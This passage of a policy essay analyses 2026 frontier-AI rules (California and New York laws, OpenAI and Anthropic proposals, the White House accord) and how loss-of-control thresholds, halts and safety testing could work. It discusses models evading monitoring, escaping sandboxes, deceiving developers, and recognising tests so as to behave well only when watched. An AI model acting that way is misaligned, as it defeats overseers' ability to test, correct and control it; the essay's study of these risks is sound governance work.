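California's law covers internal use better than most early company policies did. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its mitigations before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public cannot request these summaries, so outside scrutiny depends on the state emergency office that receives them, which has no express power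 to order a halt.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring also counts, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior. A developer might therefore not have to report a model that escaped its sandbox without deceiving or injuring anyone. Near misses of this kind led to most of the halts in the summer of 2026. To cover some of these cases, Lehane proposed requiring developers to notify any organization whose security their models had broken through and whose protected systems or data the models had accessed, altered or destroyed.

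Employees may be the best check. The act protects staff who work on safety incidents when they tell the authorities that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. They would know if the company had ignored its own halt rule, while a state official reading a quarterly summary might not.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, and must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. As in California, they must also assess and disclose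 risks from internal use of their models.

California had also considered a stricter rule, Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from using or releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Lawmakers in both states considered requiring developers to hold back dangerous models, but passed disclosure requirements instead.

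### How OpenAI complies

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a document meant to satisfy both sets of rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's official framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It divides loss of control into three tiers:

| Tier | Ability | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but not at the level of a human expert | Deceives only in narrow situations, when heavily prompted |
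| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks | Can reliably evade many kinds of test, and monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

Tier 3 closely resembles the level that Google DeepMind removed from its own framework six weeks earlier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no loss-of-control threshold, so the company probably has these tiers because the EU requires them.

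OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and does not link any of them to particular mitigations. Its general rule for all risks is that if too much risk remains after mitigation, it will not deploy the model until further measures reduce that risk enough. A model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This implies that a model with unacceptable risk would not get approval, but OpenAI does not promise to halt its development. OpenAI says it considers both the scale and the probability of harm, but it gives no figure for acceptable risk.

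The Preparedness Framework contains OpenAI's clearest promise to halt, and it is much firmer than the one in the other document. OpenAI says it will halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the company has named the other document as its framework for California, so breaking this promise would not obviously violate the law's requirement that companies follow the frameworks they name. It might still violate the ban on misleading statements.

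The governance framework is also vague about internal use, because OpenAI does not explain which cases it means. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. OpenAI says it has treated a model as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, which is better than the law requires. It did much the same with Astra in August.

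### Employees and the White House

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Starting with tools is reasonable because governments can't enforce a joint slowdown without some way to detect cheating, but the letter doesn't specify what would trigger a slowdown or under what conditions development could resume.

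In September, Dario Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls.

On September 29, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, making voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

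The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. During that month, an auditor can still usefully check whether a company follows its own procedures. But an auditor can tell a company to stop only if the standards specify when it should, and neither deadline requires a capability threshold or a halt. The January standards could include such a requirement, and would then matter much more than the audits.

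### A government power to block training

The most far-reaching proposal was Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30. It outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

Under the plan, as described in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), companies would have to assess each frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or government-licensed private testers would test models for several dangers, including loss of control. The government could block a release or an internal training run through a defined administrative process, so that officials could not act arbitrarily or in secret.

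Amodei previously considered pacing AI development by capping the computing power companies use to improve their models. He now prefers that a qualified agency block any model that reaches a capability threshold without safety and security to match. He reasons that a threshold rewards companies for making models safer, while a cap only slows them down.

Parekh compares this to a license to train, which seems right. It is also the only 2026 proposal under which a missing safeguard would lead to a halt that the developer could not end by itself. It is still an early outline, with no thresholds and no decision on what evidence would satisfy the agency. Even so, it would fix the weakness common to the company frameworks and the EU Code, which leave the judgment to the developer.

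Amodei considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

#### A wait before AI builds the next AI

Amodei's proposed speed limit would have a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh, citing Reuters, points out that this is far longer than the 14 days Anthropic is trying out.

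In a hypothetical example, a company produces a much stronger model every 180 days. With a 14-day wait before each model can help with research, the newest one is available for that work 92 percent of the time before the next arrives. A 60-day wait reduces this to 67 percent, and a 90-day wait to 50 percent. If AI speeds up the work so that a new model arrives every 90 days, the figures fall to 84 percent, 33 percent and zero. A fixed wait therefore restrains progress more as progress speeds up, as a speed limit on self-improvement should, but a 14-day wait has only a slight effect.

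The waiting period starts without anyone having to prove anything, which is its main advantage when the evidence is ambiguous. But it ends on a fixed date, even if no one has found a safeguard. It would work best combined with the power to block a model, since evaluators could use the time to gather the evidence the agency needs.

Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post from the AI Futures Project. He opposes a policy of halting only when a company fails to convince auditors that its model is safe. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. As a stopgap, he suggests banning the use of any model less than six months old for AI research, or strictly limiting the computing power that companies use for such research.

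Westover mainly fears that auditors would approve dangerous models, because nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case and companies would press for approval. To a lesser extent, he worries that the system might pause development for too long. Both problems could arise if there is no accepted standard of proof, because the outcome would then depend heavily on who the auditors are and how much pressure they face.

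### OpenAI's successive thresholds

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published a proposal for evolving limits on superintelligence. Safeguards would have to be demonstrated at each threshold, and the first test would be monitorability. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

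perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. If a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing at random among four equally likely tokens each time.

Perplexity has some advantages as a shared measure. It takes little compute to calculate, changes smoothly, and is available throughout pretraining, so a regulator could anticipate when a model will reach a threshold. But scores are comparable only if companies use the same text, which their models have not been trained on, and adjust for differences in how the models divide it into tokens. Reinforcement learning can also make a model far better at acting on its own without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Perplexity doesn't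 measure a model's aims or its developer's safeguards, so it could indicate when a company must make its case but not whether the case is good.

In its most ambitious proposal, OpenAI wrote that it would rather go without superintelligence than let people lose control of their future by building it. Taken literally, this means halting indefinitely if no safeguard is good enough. But as Constantin notes, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In September, Lehane had called for mandatory national requirements and shared standards for when development should slow or stop, so the company is not opposed to a role for government.

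The table compares the laws and proposals.

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | How others check | If no safeguard qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Unacceptable systemic risk, now or foreseeably soon | The developer; the Commission can recall a model | Reports to the AI Office | The developer may not proceed |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Thresholds in the developer's own framework | The developer | Published frameworks and incident reports | The developer must do what its framework promises |
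| Employees' letter | None; it asks for tools for pacing | The US government, with other countries | Would depend on the tools | No rule |
| White House accord | No capability threshold in the announced deadlines | The companies | Outside auditors | No binding rule |
| Amodei's plan | A capability threshold without matching safeguards; a wait for much stronger models | A government agency | Licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The agency can block release or training |
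| OpenAI's proposal | Successive capability thresholds | Not specified | Not specified | Developers should not pass the threshold; no penalty specified |

Congress would have to pass Amodei's plan, and AI legislation has largely stalled there. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. However, President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and any bill would still require his signature or a veto override. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. If Congress does nothing, states could add a halt rule to their existing laws.

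### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that leading companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition is driving companies to take risks and wants regulation, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down.

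Companies in this position do stand to gain. A slowdown that froze the current ranking would benefit the leader, and the cost of licensed testing would burden newcomers more. Lehane replies that the requirements should apply only to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems, and that letting those laboratories largely write their own rules, as they do now, is what concentrates power.

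That reply is good but incomplete. A capability threshold restrains the leading companies first, and a wait after each much stronger model gives others time to catch up. Neither seems likely to protect Anthropic from a smaller rival in the short run. The danger of capture is greater in details such as who licenses the testers, who pays them and who writes the standard for adequate safeguards. Karpf's objection is therefore a reason to prefer a public agency to an agreement among companies. Amodei's plan mostly satisfies that objection, but OpenAI's November proposal does not.

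### Antitrust

Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break US antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Concern for safety is not a reliable defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Encouragement from officials may not protect competitors either, since the Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that informal government approval gave the oil companies no immunity.

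The legal risk is most serious for a private agreement on how capable models may become. OpenAI's proposal would be such an agreement if companies adopted it without a law. Agreeing on how to test models or report incidents is much safer legally, because it doesn't limit what anyone sells. A company that decides on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did in November, has not made an agreement.

Congress could remove most of the antitrust difficulty with a joint halt by requiring the halt or granting an exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defense when they act under certain government-approved voluntary agreements. Antitrust law is therefore a good argument against leaving a joint halt to the companies, but not against legislation.

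### Foreign competitors and verification

A halt in the United States would not bind developers in China. This is Amodei's first reason for opposing a general pause, and the same objection applies to some extent to any power to block training.

How much a delay would matter depends partly on the American lead. Westover estimates the lead at several months and thinks it is larger than it looks, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by building on American work. If the lead were six months and each 90-day wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days, two waits would eliminate it. The actual loss would be smaller, since other research would continue and developers who follow the leader would also slow down somewhat. An open-ended block would be more difficult, because the government would have to keep it in place as the lead shrank.

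The argument from foreign competition is also limited in the same way as the two-developer example in an earlier section. If nobody knows how to control a certain kind of model, building it first offers little protection against a rival that builds it second. A joint halt is the better response, and it requires verification.

Verification looks manageable within one country. Amodei's embedded evaluators, some of whom Anthropic has already begun working with, would resemble the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks. They could read logs and question staff. Enforcing a waiting period would require this, because a prohibited training run is fairly easy to notice but an engineer asking the newest model for help with research code is not.

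Verification between countries is much harder, and the capability thresholds Amodei prefers would make it harder still. An inspector can estimate computing power from a data center's chip count and electricity use, but needs access to the model to check whether it has crossed a capability threshold. China and the United States are unlikely to give each other that access. A capability threshold may work better in domestic law, while a cap on computing power, though cruder, may work better in a treaty.

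The United States and China have made only a small start on cooperating over AI. In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that China's account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in November that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

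These statements could help justify a joint halt, because a model that its developers cannot control would clearly violate the principle that China endorsed. But neither government has named a capability that would trigger a halt, or offered to let the other verify that it had halted. The incident channel may be the most useful part so far, because if a model escaped in one country, the other government could learn of it quickly and both would have a specific event to respond to.

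## What a threshold means when no mitigation is known to work

Suppose a model crosses a loss-of-control threshold and nobody knows of a safeguard that works. Companies and researchers have understood such a threshold in four ways: as a rule to stop, as a burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as a warning that prompts research and disclosure, and as a relative rule that permits anything that adds little to the risk rivals already pose. Many frameworks mix these, so two companies with identical test results could make opposite decisions while each followed its own policy.

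### A rule to stop

On the strictest reading, a developer without the required safeguard must stop developing and using the model. SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) explains the reasoning behind such a rule. The developer, or preferably a regulator, first sets a risk tolerance, ideally as a probability and a severity. The developer then pairs each measurable sign of danger, usually a capability, with a measurable level of protection that would keep the risk within that tolerance. In the paper's invented example, a model that scores 60 percent on a cybersecurity test needs a certain level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year.

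Fixing any two of risk tolerance, model capability and level of protection determines the third. Few mitigations exist for the gravest AI risks, so developers can't always choose more protection. If the risk tolerance is also fixed, they can adjust only capability. A threshold with no known mitigation is then a cap on capability, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* requires the developer to pause development until the protection is good enough.

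A developer can satisfy a stop rule with evidence either that the model is below the threshold or that the protection meets the required level. The model's benefits and competitors' behavior are irrelevant, so outsiders can check compliance fairly easily.

The rule can stop a harmless model, because a capability is only a proxy for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that capability thresholds often neglect the circumstances that affect how likely harm is. The rule can also fail to stop a dangerous model, because it applies only if the developer declares the threshold crossed. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) write that a firm limit on risk itself has a similar problem, because it encourages companies to produce low estimates and the uncertainty makes those estimates look plausible. They suggest breaking a risk into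 steps and having a different assessor estimate each one, so that nobody can easily steer the result.

### A burden of proof

A threshold can instead require the developer to show that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, as a mandatory safety case would. If nobody has the evidence to show this, the developer must stop, just as it would under a stop rule.

A simple formula shows how much the developer would have to prove. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigations:

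residual risk = chance that the model is dangerously misaligned × chance that the safeguards then fail

Suppose, for illustration, that the developer will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the model is dangerously misaligned. The safeguards must then fail no more than 1 percent of the time, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Now suppose testing can show only that the safeguards fail no more than 30 percent of the time. The developer has to assume a residual risk of 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 30 in 10,000, which is 30 times its tolerance. The true risk may be far lower, but the developer can't show that it is.

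The developer could close the gap with better safeguards and better tests, or by lowering its estimate of the chance of misalignment from 1 in 100 to 1 in 3,000. Lowering the estimate is much easier on paper. Nobody has measured this chance as a frequency. A particular model either is dangerously misaligned or isn't, and the 1 percent expresses the developer's uncertainty. Someone who put the chance at 20 percent would accept a safeguard failure rate of only 1 in 2,000.

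The tolerance in the example is also lenient. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year across industries and countries. The example model would exceed even the 1 in a million limit by a factor of 3,000.

Stelling and colleagues found that no company had shown that its thresholds and the safeguards paired with them would keep the remaining risk within the company's own tolerance. They also found that no company had set a measurable target for its misuse safeguards, such as a limit of 1 percent on successful jailbreaks, although misuse is an easier case than loss of control.

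### How many clean tests are enough

To support the 1 percent figure, a developer could test its safeguards repeatedly and count the failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If none fail, the developer can rule out any failure rate that would make that result less than 5 percent likely, which leaves an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three.

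*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials in which no patient suffers the harm being studied, but warns that the absence of cases does not show that a drug is harmless. About 300 trials without a failure support an upper limit of 1 percent on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the exact number as 299 for tests of AI models. A limit of 30 percent requires only nine such trials. If one trial fails, the developer would need roughly 470 trials in total to support the 1 percent limit.

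The figure of 300 trials is for a limit on the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If a misaligned model could make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, it would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that overall chance to 1 percent, the safeguards could miss only about 1 attempt in 10,000, and the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a miss to show that they meet this limit.

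If the company instead shuts the model down the first time it catches an attempt, the model can try again only if its first attempt succeeded. The total risk then stays at 1 percent, and 300 trials are again enough. A firm promise to stop after one caught attempt is therefore very valuable to a developer that relies mainly on monitoring.

The trials also have to be independent and typical of real use. Three hundred variations on ten scenarios may provide little more evidence than ten trials. A developer that keeps adjusting and retesting the model until it gets a clean run cannot use the rule, because it chose when to stop based on the results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a stopping rule that avoids this mistake, but its guarantee requires assumptions about how failures are distributed. Without them, a developer can't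 promise in advance that any number of tests will bring the limit on unseen failures below 100 percent.

The rule doesn't hold if the model behaves differently when tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in half of real cases, but recognizes 99 percent of tests and behaves well in those. It would misbehave in only 0.5 percent of tests, and would have a 22 percent chance of passing 299 in a row. If it recognized every test, it would pass them all. The calculation would still be correct for tests, but it couldn't be used to estimate how often the model misbehaves in real use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

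Kaur explains why more trials do not solve this. If a model works out that it is being tested and then decides how to behave, all its answers reflect that one decision. Any number of answers can provide no more evidence than the decision does.

Better tests would help more than longer ones. Kaur imagines a procedure that draws harmful behavior from 90 percent of dangerous models and only 10 percent of safe ones. If a model showed no harmful behavior under this procedure, the odds that it is dangerous would fall by a factor of nine. A standard benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide equally strong evidence that a model causes harm once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000. But to know that a procedure is this accurate, researchers would need examples of dangerous models, and the ones they train deliberately may not resemble those that arise by accident.

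### A warning

A threshold may also require only that the developer investigate, publish its findings and fund more research when a model crosses it. Google DeepMind's exploratory levels worked this way, and Anthropic's rewritten policy mostly does. A report satisfies the requirement whatever its findings, so the developer in the example could announce a risk 30 times its tolerance and carry on.

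Koessler and colleagues make the best argument for a flexible threshold. They recommend that limits on risk should inform decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and there may be dangers nobody has thought of. The knowledge needed to estimate risk is also divided between companies, which know most about the models, and governments, which know most about malicious actors and society's weak points.

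This doesn't justify a threshold without consequences. Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding a limit might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have a veto, or to commission more tests from outsiders. For now, they would rely mainly on capability thresholds, and they give pausing as an example of how to respond when one is crossed. Their argument is a good reason to let someone overrule a doubtful number, but not to let the developer ignore it.

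Koessler and colleagues also favor setting the limit in advance, because companies have strong incentives to argue afterwards that whatever risk they find is acceptable. A threshold that serves only as a warning leaves them free to do so, though it also gives them less reason to understate the risk, since they can continue regardless. But someone else must then be able to act on what they report.

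### A relative rule

The relative rule forbids a developer only from actions that would add substantially to the risk its competitors already create. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to comparisons with competitors.

To use the rule honestly, a company must show that a rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues think all three are very difficult to show. Companies struggle to assess even their own models, and rivals may keep their safeguards secret.

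Even with better information, the rule would not work for loss of control, because the risks from separate models largely add up, as the earlier example of two developers showed. Williams and colleagues also warn that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

Another problem is that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline. Analysts can estimate how often cyberattacks would happen without AI and then measure what a model adds, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that without AI there would be no risk of losing control of it. That leaves other companies' models as the comparison, and those keep becoming more capable.

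If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can grow without anyone breaking the rule. If each release is allowed to add 10 percent to the existing risk, ten releases can multiply it by 2.6 and twenty by 6.7. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman and colleagues warn that comparing each model with the last is a slippery slope, particularly when developers publish the weights. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that companies do not consistently specify whether their baseline is a world without modern AI or the riskiest models already available.

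The rule also becomes more permissive as the industry becomes more dangerous. *marginal risk is bs*, a discussion on LessWrong, considers three developers that each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 99.2 percent. If one developer stopped, it would still be 96 percent, so each can claim to add only 3.2 percentage points, which makes the rule useless when the danger is greatest.

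Safety regulators sometimes use relative rules. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This principle works if the existing system is already acceptably safe. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more people. They also point to asbestos cases in which a worker was exposed at several mines. Some courts would hold every mine owner liable, even though no single owner's precautions would have prevented the disease.

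The table applies each reading to the example model, with its 1 percent chance of misalignment and a 30 percent limit on safeguard failure.

| Reading | Decision | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule to stop | Stop | A safeguard that meets the required level |
| Burden of proof | Stop, because the risk the developer must assume is 30 times its tolerance | Stronger evidence, or a lower estimate of the chance of misalignment |
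| Warning | Publish the figure and continue | A decision by someone with the power to intervene |
| Relative rule | Continue if a rival's model is about as dangerous | The rival withdraws its model or improves its safeguards |

### How a British regulator treats unacceptable risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, uses a framework that combines a firm limit with a burden of proof. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions:

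- **Broadly acceptable.** HSE usually asks for nothing beyond reasonably practicable precautions. As a guide, the person's risk of death is below 1 in a million a year.
- **Tolerable.** People may accept the risk for the sake of its benefits, provided that those responsible assess it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically.
- **Unacceptable.** HSE rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless someone can modify it to reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. As a guide, this region begins at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk.

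Under HSE's approach, an activity normally stops if its risk is above the limit and nobody can reduce it. Competition or national security would justify continuing only if a regulator, rather than the developer, judged it an exceptional reason. HSE also does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of safety, although it gives some weight to a lack that persists after a thorough search. That standard is sensible for alignment tests if the search includes tests that the model does not recognize as tests.

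HSE's figures for individual risk are a poor fit for global catastrophes. If the example's 30 in 10,000 were a yearly chance of killing everyone, each person's risk would be 30 times the public limit. But if the catastrophe killed 1 percent of humanity, about 80 million people, the average person's risk would be 0.3 in 10,000 a year, which is within the limit even though hardly anyone would call it tolerable. HSE allows for this by also considering society's concern about events that kill many people at once. It holds that some consequences are too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are.

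The framework also allows some flexibility. HSE describes its figures as guidelines, and its earlier document on nuclear power says that it does not apply exactly the same limits to every industry. AI developers have much less to base an estimate on than most industries do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says that evidence for the effectiveness of AI safeguards is severely limited, because many are new and some have no record of sustained use.

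HSE warns against using the need for more information as an excuse to put off a decision. If a developer keeps running a model while it studies the risk for longer, it is in effect accepting that risk.

### Halting as a mitigation

Halting can count as a mitigation. A model that nobody is running can't act, so its contribution to the residual risk falls almost to zero. But a halt reduces only the risk from what the company stops. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 of the 30 in 10,000 come from a new model's internal use, 6 from older models and 4 from the possible theft of weights. Stopping internal use of the new model leaves a risk of 10 in 10,000, which is still ten times the tolerance.

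The risk from other developers also remains. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race in which each company considers only its own share of a common danger but gets the full benefit of finishing sooner. In the model, a rule that binds every company reduces the risk far more than one company's restraint. The model's figures are illustrative, not measured, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size. The result supports a common rule, but a company is still responsible for stopping an AI model whose own risk is too high.

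If a company halts work without setting a restart condition, it will either wait indefinitely for proof that nobody knows how to provide or resume arbitrarily, because a deadline has passed, a rival has released something or managers have lost patience. The companies that halted work in 2026 mostly set conditions they could meet by installing particular measures. This suited flaws they already understood, but when nobody knows which measure would work, a company can only guess which ones to require.

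But a developer can specify a result without knowing how to achieve it. In the example, work could resume once independent testers had shown, with 95 percent confidence, that the safeguards fail no more than 1 percent of the time. The developer would also have to specify what counts as a failure, who runs the trials, how the testers know that the model treats the trials like real work, and what happens after a failed trial. A strict rule would require the developer to fix the cause of the failure and restart the count of trials.

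With present methods, a company might be unable to meet that condition for years, and it should say so when it sets the condition. It could still review the evidence on fixed dates, as long as a review does not automatically lead to a restart. It should also write the condition before the halt, because Koessler and colleagues' warning about motivated reasoning applies at least as strongly to a company that is losing money while its models are idle.

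### A blank or a nominal safeguard

The most practical objection is that companies will change a threshold if they cannot meet its requirements. Google DeepMind dropped the level for which it had no mitigation, and as Anthropic's models approached a threshold, the company replaced its promise to pause. On this view, a modest safeguard that a company installs reduces risk more than a strict requirement that the company abandons when it would take effect.

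This is a good prediction of what companies will do, but that doesn't mean they should fill the gap with whatever they have. A safeguard adopted mainly so that the company can say it has one lets the company continue when its policy would otherwise require it to stop. It may also persuade the board and the public that somebody has dealt with the danger. If the company lists no safeguard, everyone can see that the problem is unsolved, and outsiders can also see if it later removes the threshold. A nominal safeguard lets the company weaken its commitment just as much without changing the text of its policy.

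A company that has no mitigation to list for a threshold can still describe how it plans to develop one. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that nobody yet has a process that can provide strong assurance that a dangerous model is safe. It asks developers to have credible plans for creating such a process and to specify the assumptions behind them. If a company published its plan, outsiders could at least judge whether the research was making progress.

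Leaving the mitigation blank is better than listing a modest safeguard only if the developer must stop, or ask someone else's permission to continue, until it has a mitigation to list. If work continues regardless, the company has admitted the gap without taking any more care. A modest safeguard would then be better, provided the company described it as modest.

HSE's experience suggests why thresholds for AI are hard to keep. Its limits "rarely bite" because most British industries operate well within them, so few companies would gain much from changing them. A strict loss-of-control threshold would restrict the leading developers almost as soon as it took effect, and they would have good reason to want it changed. Whoever sets one should therefore do so well before any model is close to it, and should not let the developer change it alone.
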